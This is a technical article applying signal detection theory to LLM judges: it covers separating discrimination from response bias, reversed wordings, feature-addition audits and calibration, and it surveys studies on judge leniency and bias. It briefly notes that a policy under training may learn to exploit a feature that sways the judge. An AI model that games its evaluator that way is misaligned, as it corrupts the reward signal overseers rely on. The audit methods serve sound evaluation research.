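The full scores also give a more precise estimate of $d'$ from the same labels. If the equal-width model holds, estimating judge A's $d'$ from its AUC instead of its verdicts reduces the standard error from 0.21 to about 0.16, with 100 responses of each kind. Verdicts alone would need about 70% more labelled responses to match that precision. The standard error of the AUC itself is about 0.025.

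AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for the yes-probability, its logarithm and the log-odds, unless rounding creates ties. If a judge returns 1.00 for many responses, each tie between a good and a bad response pulls AUC toward 0.5, so it is best to store the log-odds at full precision. For group-relative training, the relevant AUC compares good and bad responses to the same prompt, as described earlier.

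### When the two curves have different widths

So far we have assumed that both bell curves have the same width. The z-ROC, a plot of $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ at many thresholds, tests this assumption. If both curves are normal, the points form a straight line whose slope $s$ is the standard deviation of the curve for bad responses divided by that of the curve for good responses. A slope of 1 means the widths are equal, and a slope below 1 means the evidence varies more among good responses than among bad ones.

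With unequal widths, $d'$ at a single threshold depends on where the threshold is. Suppose the evidence from bad responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from good responses has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The slope is 1/1.6, or about 0.63. Only the threshold changes in this table:

| Threshold | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $d_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
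| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 1.81 | 1.50 |

An auditor with only $d'$ would conclude that the judge discriminates much better when it is strict. Kornbrot (2005) warns in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* that $d'$ at an arbitrary threshold is no longer free of bias when the widths differ.

The last column holds a measure that corrects for this, $d_a$. It divides the distance between the centres by an average of the two widths (the square root of the mean variance), and an auditor can compute it from any one point on the curve if the slope is known:

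$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr]$$

When $s = 1$, $d_a$ equals $d'$, and in general AUC equals $\Phi(d_a/\sqrt{2})$. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* prints the formula for $d_a$ with $s$ multiplying $z(H)$, which is correct only if $s$ is the good curve's width divided by the bad curve's.

Whether judges A and B discriminate equally well also depends on the slope. If both had a slope of 0.63, judge A's $d_a$ would be 1.72 and judge B's 1.27, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.82. Judge A would then be the better judge as well as the more lenient one. Two pairs of rates can't show whether the judges are equal, because many pairs of curves pass through the same two points, so an auditor should check the full scores first. From here on, both judges have a slope of 1.

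### What moves when only the threshold moves

The rows below use different thresholds but the same discrimination, with a $d'$ of 1.53 and an AUC of 0.86. Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| $c$ | $H$ | $F$ | Youden's J | Accuracy, 50% good | Accuracy, 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.51 (judge B) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
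| −0.51 (judge A) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| −1.00 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| −1.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

J measures discrimination at a single threshold, and a poor threshold lowers J. It peaks at the neutral criterion and falls to 0.22 at the most lenient one, where the judge accepts 77% of bad responses. Judges A and B have the same J only because their thresholds are equally far from the midpoint.

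Accuracy also depends on the mix of responses. In the last column it rises from 0.63 to 0.91 as the judge becomes more lenient, although always answering yes would score 0.90. This happens because accuracy is highest when $c \times d' = \ln\frac{1-g}{g}$, where $g$ is the share of good responses. Kornbrot gives a more general form of this rule that also covers unequal rewards and penalties. With $g = 0.9$ and $d' = 1.53$, the best $c$ is −1.43, at which the judge accepts three quarters of the bad responses. An engineer who tunes a judge for accuracy on a test set of mostly good responses will unintentionally make it very lenient.

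### The case for J in choosing a judge

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right single number for choosing a judge whose verdicts will be averaged to compare models. The mean yes-rate is $gH + (1-g)F$, as before, so when the share of good responses $g$ changes by $\Delta g$, the mean changes by

$$(H - F)\,\Delta g = J\,\Delta g$$

If a judge has a J of 0.50, its mean verdict therefore rises by half of any increase in the share of good responses, however lenient the judge is. When that share rises from 50% to 70%, as in the earlier example with judge B, judge A's mean verdict also rises by 0.10. The smaller J is, the more easily sampling noise hides a real difference.

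Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of $H$ and $1 - F$. It equals $(J+1)/2$, so it ranks judges in the same order as $J$ but uses the familiar scale on which 0.5 is chance. Neither $J$ nor balanced accuracy depends on the proportion of good responses or on which answer counts as "yes". Both need only verdicts, so they also work for human annotators who give no probabilities. F1, a common alternative, changes with the proportion of good responses and leaves out correct rejections.

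One example compares two candidates for detecting safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The sensitive candidate caught 76% of violations and wrongly flagged 15% of non-violations. The cautious one caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The cautious candidate has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the sensitive one has higher J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (0.61 against 0.49).

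The signal detection formulas separate discrimination ($d'$) from the threshold ($c$), which J combines. The sensitive candidate has a $d'$ of 1.74 and a $c$ of +0.17, against 1.58 and +0.61 for the cautious one. With only 83 violations, the difference in $d'$ is well within sampling error. Most of the difference in J comes from the threshold, and giving the cautious candidate the other's criterion would raise its J from 0.49 to about 0.57. A developer who compares the candidates by J will therefore choose the better judge to use unchanged, but may discard one that only needs a different threshold.

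The team also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each used to rank five models. Balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of choices, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's two error rates at random between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than chance. Real candidate judges are more alike, so the advantage might be smaller. The argument also assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that a judge has the same $H$ and $F$ for every model it scores. This assumption is the most likely to fail when a policy changes during training.

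Mazaheri and Mazaheri's results include a case in which J changed mainly because the threshold did. In a fresh conversation, Ministral-3-14B accepted 31% of correct solutions and 3% of faulty ones. After an earlier check and repair, it accepted 37% and 4%. By the formulas above, $d'$ rose negligibly, from 1.37 to 1.40, while $c$ fell from +1.18 to +1.02. (The study counts a reported error as the "yes", so its $c$ has the opposite sign.) Balanced accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points because a very strict judge had become slightly less strict. The same shift would have lowered a lenient judge's balanced accuracy.

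Two models with the same J can also have opposite faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* describes two models deciding whether a request called for a tool. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most requests, including many that didn't need it.

It makes sense, then, to choose the measure by the decision at hand:

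- Accuracy gives the share of correct verdicts on one particular batch, and little else.
- J is the measure for a judge whose verdicts someone will use at a fixed threshold.
- AUC suits a judge whose scores will rank responses, or whose threshold is still open.
- $d'$ is for comparing discrimination when only verdicts are available, and is safest when the criteria are similar.
- $c$ gives the direction and size of a threshold correction.

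None of them measures whether a yes-probability of 0.8 means 80%. That is calibration, which has its own measures and remedies.

### A midpoint that moves with the responses

The criterion's zero is the midpoint between the good and bad curves, which depends on the responses in the test set, and this weakness matters during training.

Judge A's threshold lies 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the bad curve. Suppose the policy's bad responses become more convincing, shifting the bad curve up by half a standard deviation, while its good responses stay the same. The hit rate remains 0.90, but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60. As a result, $d'$ falls to 1.03 and $c$ falls from −0.51 to −0.76. The lower $c$ makes the judge look more lenient, although it requires as much evidence as before.

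Whenever $F$ changes alone, $c$ changes by half as much as $d'$. Zhou and colleagues' judge accepted 32% of wrong maths solutions from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. If its hit rate were the same for both, $d'$ would be 1.42 lower and $c$ 0.71 lower for the strong model. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* makes the same objection to comparing criteria between benchmarks. It instead uses questions written about simple physical situations, for which a fixed rule computes the strength of the evidence, so that every model's criterion is measured from the same zero.

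An auditor can look at $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ separately. If the new responses make the judge more likely to say yes in general, both rise by about the same amount and $d'$ stays about the same. If the errors have become more convincing, only $z(F)$ rises, and $d'$ falls. A stricter threshold can offset a general increase in yes answers without reducing discrimination, but it can't restore the judge's ability to detect convincing errors.

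### Is the evidence really a bell curve?

A judge's log-odds can be recorded and used as the underlying quantity that $d'$ and $c$ assume, despite the common objection that a language model may contain nothing like the hidden, normally distributed quantity in the theory. The log-odds need not be normally distributed themselves. An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it is enough that some increasing transformation would make both distributions normal at once. Yes-probabilities can therefore crowd near 0 and 1 without violating the assumption, but a curved z-ROC does violate it.

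The choice of the normal curve seems to matter little. Kornbrot compares it with the logistic curve, for which discrimination is half the difference between the log-odds of $H$ and of $F$. On that scale, judges A and B are again equal, at 1.30. Balakrishnan and colleagues had called the standard measures fatally flawed, and Kornbrot replied using their own data, in which four people made visual judgments and rated their confidence. The normal and logistic versions fitted about equally well, but measures based on the area under the ROC curve were the most consistent.

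Jon-Paul Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* is a much larger test on language models, with hypotheses and analyses registered before data collection. Three models (Llama-3-8B in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct) answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, settings that control how randomly a model chooses words, for 168,000 trials in total. The evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and the "signal" was a correct answer. The models answered questions rather than judging someone else's responses, so the results apply only indirectly to judges.

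The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was between 0.54 and 0.63 for the instruction-tuned models and between 0.78 and 0.84 for the base model. These slopes suggest that confidence varies more among correct answers than among wrong ones. However, the study also estimated the ratio of the widths by directly fitting the confidence curves for correct and wrong answers. For the base model on one question set, this ratio was 1.17, while the slope was 0.78. The two values should match if both curves are normal, but here they differ on which curve is wider.

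Summary measures can also rank models differently. At a temperature of 1, Mistral had a higher $d_a$ than the instruction-tuned Llama (1.97 against 1.39) but a lower AUC (0.71 against 0.77). Cacioli takes the higher $d_a$ as a sign that Mistral discriminates better. But if the underlying distributions are normal, a $d_a$ of 1.97 implies an AUC of 0.92, far above the measured 0.71. Cacioli also warns that Mistral's $d_a$ changes with how the scores are binned, while its AUC does not, so the AUC seems more reliable.

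The main hypothesis was that temperature would shift the criterion and leave discrimination unchanged, as a change in payoffs does in experiments with people. The criterion shifted from about −2.88 at the lowest temperature to about −1.40 at the highest, but AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%, so the models had not become more knowledgeable. A higher temperature changes which answer the model writes, so the items differed between temperatures.

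A judge that scores a fixed response without reasoning first doesn't have this problem, because temperature only divides its log-odds by a constant. This makes the yes-probabilities more or less extreme but doesn't change the order or sign of the log-odds, so AUC stays the same, as do $d'$ and $c$ at a threshold of 0.5. If the judge reasons first, temperature changes the reasoning, and Cacioli's result becomes more relevant.

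Cacioli answers the general objection by calling the mapping "functional, not literal", meaning that signal detection theory is used to separate two components of performance, as in medical diagnosis, and not to describe how a model works inside. This defence is fair if the separation works in practice, so that changing a model's bias should change $c$ and leave $d'$ roughly unchanged.

Laubrock tested this by telling models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The criterion $c$ moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both instructions. Over all 72, $c$ changed by 1.19 on average. The average change in $d'$ was 0.14, in no consistent direction, though in 28 cases $d'$ changed by more than sampling error would explain. In the 14 comparisons where the answers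 varied freely, which give the cleanest evidence, $c$ shifted reliably every time and $d'$ only three times.

The measures $d'$ and $c$ therefore separate discrimination from response bias well, but not exactly. When $c$ changes a lot, a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in $d'$ is weak evidence that discrimination has changed, even if the test set is large enough to make the change in $d'$ statistically significant. If the z-ROC is curved or its slope is far from 1, an auditor should rely on AUC for discrimination and report $H$ and $F$ at the threshold in use.

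## Finding what moves the criterion

A criterion of −0.51 shows that judge A is lenient but doesn't explain why. The judge may favour the word "Yes", or whichever option comes first. Its instructions may be lax, or something in the responses, such as a confident tone, may make it more likely to approve. To find the cause, an auditor changes one of these things, keeps the truth labels the same, and measures the hit and false-alarm rates again.

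### Reversing the question

A judge may answer "Yes" too often to "Is this answer correct?" because it requires too little evidence of correctness or because it is biased toward the word "Yes". The auditor can distinguish these causes by also asking "Is this answer wrong?", where "No" means approval. A judge that requires too little evidence will answer "No" too often to this second question, while one biased toward "Yes" will answer "Yes" too often to both.

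The log-odds give the size of each effect. If $L_1$ is the log-odds of "Yes" to the original question and $L_2$ the log-odds of "Yes" to the reversed one, then:

$$\text{approval} = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2} \qquad \text{preference for Yes} = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}$$

Suppose a judge gives a response a yes-probability of 0.80 on the original question and 0.45 on the reversed one. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20, so the approval is 0.79 and the preference for "Yes" is 0.59. Without that preference, the yes-probability on the original question would be 0.69 instead of 0.80. This assumes the preference is equally strong in both wordings and the two questions are exact opposites. "Is this essay good?" and "Is this essay bad?" are not exact opposites, because an essay can be neither.

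Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a version of this test on five models. Acquiescence is people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The questions concerned legal texts, for example whether a contract clause was valid. One wording offered two options ("Valid" or "Void"), another asked whether the model agreed that the clause was valid, and another asked whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased toward "No", whether "No" expresses agreement or disagreement.

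The published counts support the opposite conclusion for most of the models. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option, such as "Valid", for 2,915 of the 3,394 English questions. If it had answered by content alone, it would have said no to "Do you disagree?" about 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times. Braun treats this as an increase in "No" because Braun compares the 1,390 with the 479 times the model chose the other option.

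A simpler check is to combine the "agree" and "disagree" wordings. A model that follows the content answers "Yes" to one of the two, so its overall share of "Yes" should be 50%. Four of the models leaned toward "Yes", with shares between 60% and 65%, while GPT-4o's share was 49%. Some of that lean could come from trouble with the word "disagree". Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

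### FLIPACT

FLIPACT, the test used in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, uses reversed wordings much more systematically. It tests decisions to act rather than judgments of a response, so its findings about particular models may not hold when those models serve as judges, but its method can be applied directly to judges.

Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule calculates the evidence from the state $v$, which is zero when everything is normal, and the tool's effect $e$:

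$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + e|$$

A very dry room has $v = -2$. A humidifier adds 2, which returns the room to normal and makes $\Delta U$ +2. An industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3, which makes $\Delta U$ −3. The correct answer is yes when $\Delta U$ is above zero, which is true for half of the 1,880 questions. In a dangerously wet room the same two tools get the opposite answers, so a model can't succeed from the tool's purpose alone.

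The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}}$$

The slope $a$ measures discrimination. The criterion $\tau$ is the amount of evidence at which the model says yes half the time, and it is positive for a strict model.

The 44 open models tested had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Within a model family, discrimination mostly rose with size, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models that had a well-determined criterion with reasoning turned off, 18 were strict.

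The size of $\tau$ needs some caution, and the researchers interpret only its sign and rank. The models responded to whether an action would help, but hardly to how much, so the smooth curve describes their answers only loosely. In nine of the 21, the yes-rate did not reach one half at any level of evidence, so $\tau$ is an extrapolation. $\tau$ also behaves like $c$ divided by $d'$, so a model that discriminates poorly gets a more extreme $\tau$ for the same $c$.

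#### A threshold or a word?

For 16 of the models, the team also asked three reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" They then split the criterion into a threshold on the evidence and a preference for the word "No":

| Model | Criterion, original wording | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
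| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

GLM and Gemma look equally strict in the original wording, but for different reasons. GLM answers no to nearly everything, even when asked whether the action is a mistake. Gemma judges the actions unfavorably, and answers yes when asked whether they are mistakes. A cut-off chosen for GLM in one wording would make its bias worse if the question were reversed.

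Four of the 16 models were strict because they preferred the word "No", while the other twelve stayed strict without that preference. As a check, the team tested Jev, the decision model that returns a probability without writing any words. The split gave Jev a word preference of −0.20 ± 0.24, which is consistent with no preference.

Reasoning also moved the criterion. Turning it on in four Qwen models lowered $\tau$ by about one unit of evidence, but clearly improved discrimination in only one. An auditor who changes this setting has to measure the judge again.

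#### Moving the criterion on purpose

If discrimination and the criterion are separate, we should be able to change one without the other. The researchers first tried this by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. They derived the vector from the model's own yes and no answers, without using the correct answers. On a tool-use benchmark, steering lowered Mistral-Small-24B's $c$ from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of requests on which it called a tool from 37% to 55%. Steering moved 11 of 16 models significantly toward acting, but only four also passed the other checks, which included a comparison with random vectors.

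Next, they trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which put the change into the weights:

| Model | Criterion before | Criterion after | Change in discrimination ($a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | +0.09 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |
| Gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.02 ± 0.04 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | −0.17 ± 0.10 |

None of the changes in discrimination was significant. This is limited evidence that discrimination held steady, because the team had picked steering strengths that kept it roughly stable, and Mistral's slope still fell by more than a quarter. The results on other benchmarks are more convincing. The criterion moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark, while AUC changed by less than 0.02 wherever the team could measure it.

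Most of what the models learned on FLIPACT was a preference for "Yes". Qwen3-8B approved 30 percentage points more actions in the original wording but 11 points fewer in the reversed wording. If it had only become readier to act, approvals would have risen in both. Some of the change went beyond the word itself, because the criterion also moved on two benchmarks where the answer contains no "Yes". Training on the correct answers instead improved discrimination in all four models and brought $\tau$ close to zero, so ordinary training changes both at once.

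### Option order and strictness

To test a judge that compares two responses, the auditor swaps their order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the swap changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and between 12% and 15% of verdicts from several MiniMax models. The more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, but every judge changed some.

For a yes/no judge, the equivalent is to write "Answer No or Yes", or to offer the answers as lettered options and swap the letters. In FLIPACT, most such changes barely altered how the models ranked on discrimination (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94), but the correlation dropped to 0.58 when the lettered options put "No" first. Option order can evidently disturb a model's discrimination as well as its bias, so both are worth calculating.

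Stricter instructions are a common remedy for a lenient judge. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked whether a cited page supported a claim. With additional instructions to check the page, they caught more false citations, but their rate of wrongly rejecting valid ones rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. In Usami and colleagues' study, two judges that passed the test of picking the preferred answer under neutral wording failed it under strict wording.

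Raising the cut-off on a judge's yes-probability makes the judge stricter without changing the prompt. A strict prompt is therefore worth using only if it improves $d'$ or AUC. If it only moves $c$, it has the same effect as changing the cut-off but is less predictable.

### Adding one feature to good and bad responses

To test whether a feature of the responses affects the judge, the auditor takes a set of good and bad responses and makes a second version of each, adding a feature that doesn't affect quality, such as extra length, a confident tone or a claim to have checked the work. The judge scores both versions, and the auditor compares the change in $z(H)$ with the change in $z(F)$.

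Suppose a confident tone raises judge B's mean yes-rate from 0.35 to 0.45 on a half-good batch. Two quite different changes could produce this:

| | $H$ | $F$ | Shift in $z(H)$ | Shift in $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tone | 0.60 | 0.10 | | | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Confident tone, equal shifts | 0.73 | 0.17 | +0.36 | +0.33 | 1.57 | +0.17 |
| Confident tone, unequal shifts | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.76 | 0.78 | +0.14 |

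If the shifts are equal, the tone has moved the criterion, but if they are unequal, it has made errors harder for the judge to detect. The drop in $c$ is nearly the same in both cases, so $c$ alone can't distinguish them.

If the z-ROC slope $s$ isn't 1, a pure change of threshold moves $z(H)$ by $s$ times as much as $z(F)$, so the auditor should look for that ratio instead of equal shifts. On one benchmark, the retrained Qwen3-8B's $d'$ rose by 0.72, which looks like a large improvement, but its AUC fell by 0.01. The slope was 1.42 and $c$ had moved by 1.99, so the threshold change alone would raise $d'$ by about 0.69.

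We also can't tell from equal shifts whether the threshold fell or the evidence rose for every response. Psychologists have the same difficulty with false memories, in which people "recognise" a word that is related to a list they studied but was not on it. Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, propose that people apply a laxer criterion to related words. For a judge with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the log-odds move rather than the cut-off, so "the criterion moved" is shorthand for a change that affects good and bad responses alike.

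#### A claim to have checked the work

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test by varying only an assistant's account of checking its own work. In each of 19 tasks, the assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one. Five models then accepted or rejected the recommendation, and they could always see the review that revealed the problem. In one version of the account, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the requirement that its recommendation broke.

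The paper counts the rejection of an error as a hit, so the table below converts its figures to the convention that "yes" means approval:

| Account of the checking | Correct ones accepted ($H$) | Flawed ones accepted ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.01 | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Step by step | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Step by step, with the claim of re-examination | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.68 | +1.58 |

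These judges became stricter when the assistant claimed to have checked everything, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B accepted 42% of correct recommendations when the assistant gave no account of its checks and 4% when it gave the longest one, while Claude Opus 4.6 went only from 78% to 70%. Length alone is probably not the cause, because the longest account had no more effect than the next longest.

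The paper concludes that only the criterion moved. The shift is clear for correct recommendations, where $z(H)$ fell by about 0.53. For flawed ones, the result rests on about four acceptances out of 285 becoming none, so the value of $z(F)$ comes mainly from the log-linear correction. The researchers acknowledge that the errors were so easy to spot that the study couldn't show whether an account of checking would hide a subtler error.

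In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the judge's response said it was unclear which restaurant a review described. When the team labelled each review with its restaurant, this objection disappeared and the judges accepted more correct recommendations. Part of a judge's apparent bias toward rejection may therefore come from a flaw in the layout of its prompt. However, three of the five judges still became stricter as the account grew longer.

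#### When the judge doesn't react

A judge whose verdict doesn't change when a feature is added may be robust, or it may be insensitive to changes in the text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that altered what a text claimed and on edits that didn't. At thresholds that left the verdict unchanged on about 95% of the irrelevant edits, the judges detected only 32% of the meaningful ones, and only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". The added-feature test therefore also needs an edit that should change the verdict, to show that the judge can respond.

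#### The larger catalogues of bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 12 features. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs in which people preferred one answer. For style features, a model edited the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to remove it. The score is the share of the judge's originally correct choices that became wrong.

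Averaged over the features, the share of correct choices reversed ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging. Greater length reversed between 11% and 74% of correct choices, and citing authorities reversed between 3% and 63%. General-purpose models were mostly more robust than the fine-tuned judges.

These figures help decide which features to test first, but they can't separate the criterion from discrimination. Only the worse answer gains the feature, so any boost the feature gives appears as an error, even if it would raise the judge's rating of a good answer just as much. A judge that answers partly at random will also reverse some correct choices even when no feature is added.

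The catalogues also disagree about what counts as a bias. The catalogue that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies to decision models includes "fallacy oversight", where a judge ignores faulty reasoning if the final result is right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues instead call this an error of judgment, because the judge has failed to assess the answer's quality. In signal detection terms, they are right to separate it from bias, since a judge that can't see a fallacy has a discrimination problem.

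### Do judges say yes too often?

Many model judges say yes too readily. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs and compared their verdicts with human experts'. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this agreeableness bias. It is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that always said yes would have been right more than 92% of the time. A majority vote of all 14 judges still accepted about 81% of the invalid feedback.

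Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the smallest share of both the invalid feedback (46.5%) and the valid feedback (83.8%). These rates give a $d'$ of 1.07 and a $c$ of −0.45. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback has a $d'$ of 1.08 and a $c$ of −1.21. By this measure, Gemini was less lenient than such a judge but about as good at telling valid feedback from invalid.

An older way of modelling leniency gives a different answer. *Judging the Judges* (2024) assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability $P_+$, so $P_c$ equals Youden's J and $P_+$ equals $F/(1-J)$. Under this model, the typical judge has a $P_c of 0.21 and Gemini has 0.37, which makes Gemini considerably better. The two models disagree because the guessing model implies a straight ROC line and the bell-curve model implies a curved one.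 The judges' full scores could show which shape is right, but their verdicts alone can't.

Other judges answer no too often. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two judges, phi4 and Llama 3.2, decided which new claims another model should learn. Both rejected most of the true claims because they contradicted what the judges had already learned, even when the prompt included a trusted source and a statement that the source was correct. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study, Ministral-3-14B accepted only 31% of correct maths solutions.

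The tasks differ too much for a firm explanation. Judges may tend to approve a plausible response when they have no answer of their own to compare it with, and to reject one that contradicts an answer they do have. In any case, the results don't justify assuming that a new judge is biased toward yes, so its criterion has to be measured on the task at hand.

### When the criterion varies between responses

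Each test so far has compared averages. If the judge's criterion varies between responses, pooling the results can make a biased judge look like one that discriminates poorly.

Suppose the criterion varies around its average with a standard deviation of $s$ (no longer the z-ROC slope), independently of whether the response is good. The judge says yes when the evidence minus the criterion is above zero. The evidence has a variance of 1 and the criterion a variance of $s^2$, so their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The distance between the averages for good and bad responses hasn't changed, but the spread is wider, so:

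$$d'_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

If $s$ is 1, the $d'$ of judges A and B falls from 1.53 to 1.09 and their AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.78. Using the full scores doesn't solve the problem, because the log-odds already include whatever shifts the criterion.

A single feature can do this. Suppose half of the good responses and half of the bad ones have a confident tone, and the judge is strict with plain responses and lenient with confident ones:

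| Responses | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.53 | +1.00 |
| Confident | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.53 | −1.00 |
| All together | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0 |

The pooled $d'$ is 0.96 instead of 1.09 because a criterion with only two values doesn't follow a bell curve. The judge discriminates as well as judges A and B, and a separate cut-off for each tone would recover a $d'$ of 1.53. But an auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that the judge was neutral and rather poor, and might replace it. The auditor can't see this mistake from the pooled rates, and would have to suspect the tone and split the responses by it, or run the added-feature test.

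Psychologists have argued about this for years. Mueller and Weidemann (2008), in *Decision noise*, proposed noisy decisions as an explanation for results that violate standard signal detection theory. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, argued that noise in people's decisions, as well as in their memories, helps explain how they recognise words. They relied partly on an experiment in which people judged several words together. Each word provides its own evidence, but people judge the group against a single criterion, so changing the size of the group should affect the two kinds of noise differently.

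Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed those data, ran their own experiment, and doubted that criterion noise contributed much. Benjamin disputed this in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013), and Kellen and colleagues replied the same year, leaving the question unsettled despite experiments designed to answer it.

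Model judges are easier to study than people because they don't remember previous trials. An auditor can show a judge the same response with and without one edit, and the first reading won't affect the second. If the judge reasons before answering, the auditor can also have it score one response many times and average the scores to reduce the variation that comes from the reasoning.

The tested features won't explain all the variation in yes-probability between equally good responses. The auditor can't tell whether the rest comes from the criterion or the evidence, and has to count it as poor discrimination until someone identifies the feature responsible. The policy may learn to use that feature during training before anyone identifies it.

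## Calibrating the yes-probability

The same yes-probability can mean different things from two judges that discriminate equally well. Suppose judges A and B score a batch in which half of the responses are good. Their log-odds have the right spread, but A is too lenient and B too strict. Of the responses each judge scores at 0.80, about 65% of A's and about 90% of B's are good, compared with 80% for a calibrated judge. This matters when someone uses the probability itself, as a reward, against a cut-off or in an average, rather than only to rank responses.

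### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The auditor sorts the responses into bins by yes-probability, typically ten bins of equal width. In each bin $m$, the auditor compares the mean yes-probability $\bar p_m$ with the share of good responses $\bar y_m$. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses $n_m$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\right|$$

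Suppose a judge scores 100 responses at 0.9, of which 70 are good, and another 100 at 0.3, of which 30 are good. The gaps between the score and the fraction of good responses are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. A program that returns 0.5 for every response would have an ECE of zero, because half of the 200 responses are good, but it would be useless as a judge because it can't tell good responses from bad ones.

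The Brier score exposes the constant guess. It is the mean squared difference between the yes-probability and the truth label, which is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. If a response has a true chance $q$ of being good and the judge returns $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest at $p = q$, so a judge can't improve it by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, is also strictly proper.

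The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the yes-probability and the share of good responses at that yes-probability. The name is confusing, since a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far those shares lie from the overall share of good responses, $g$, so it rewards a judge for separating good from bad. Uncertainty is $g(1-g)$, which depends only on the batch. For the example, the parts work out as follows:

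| Scores | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
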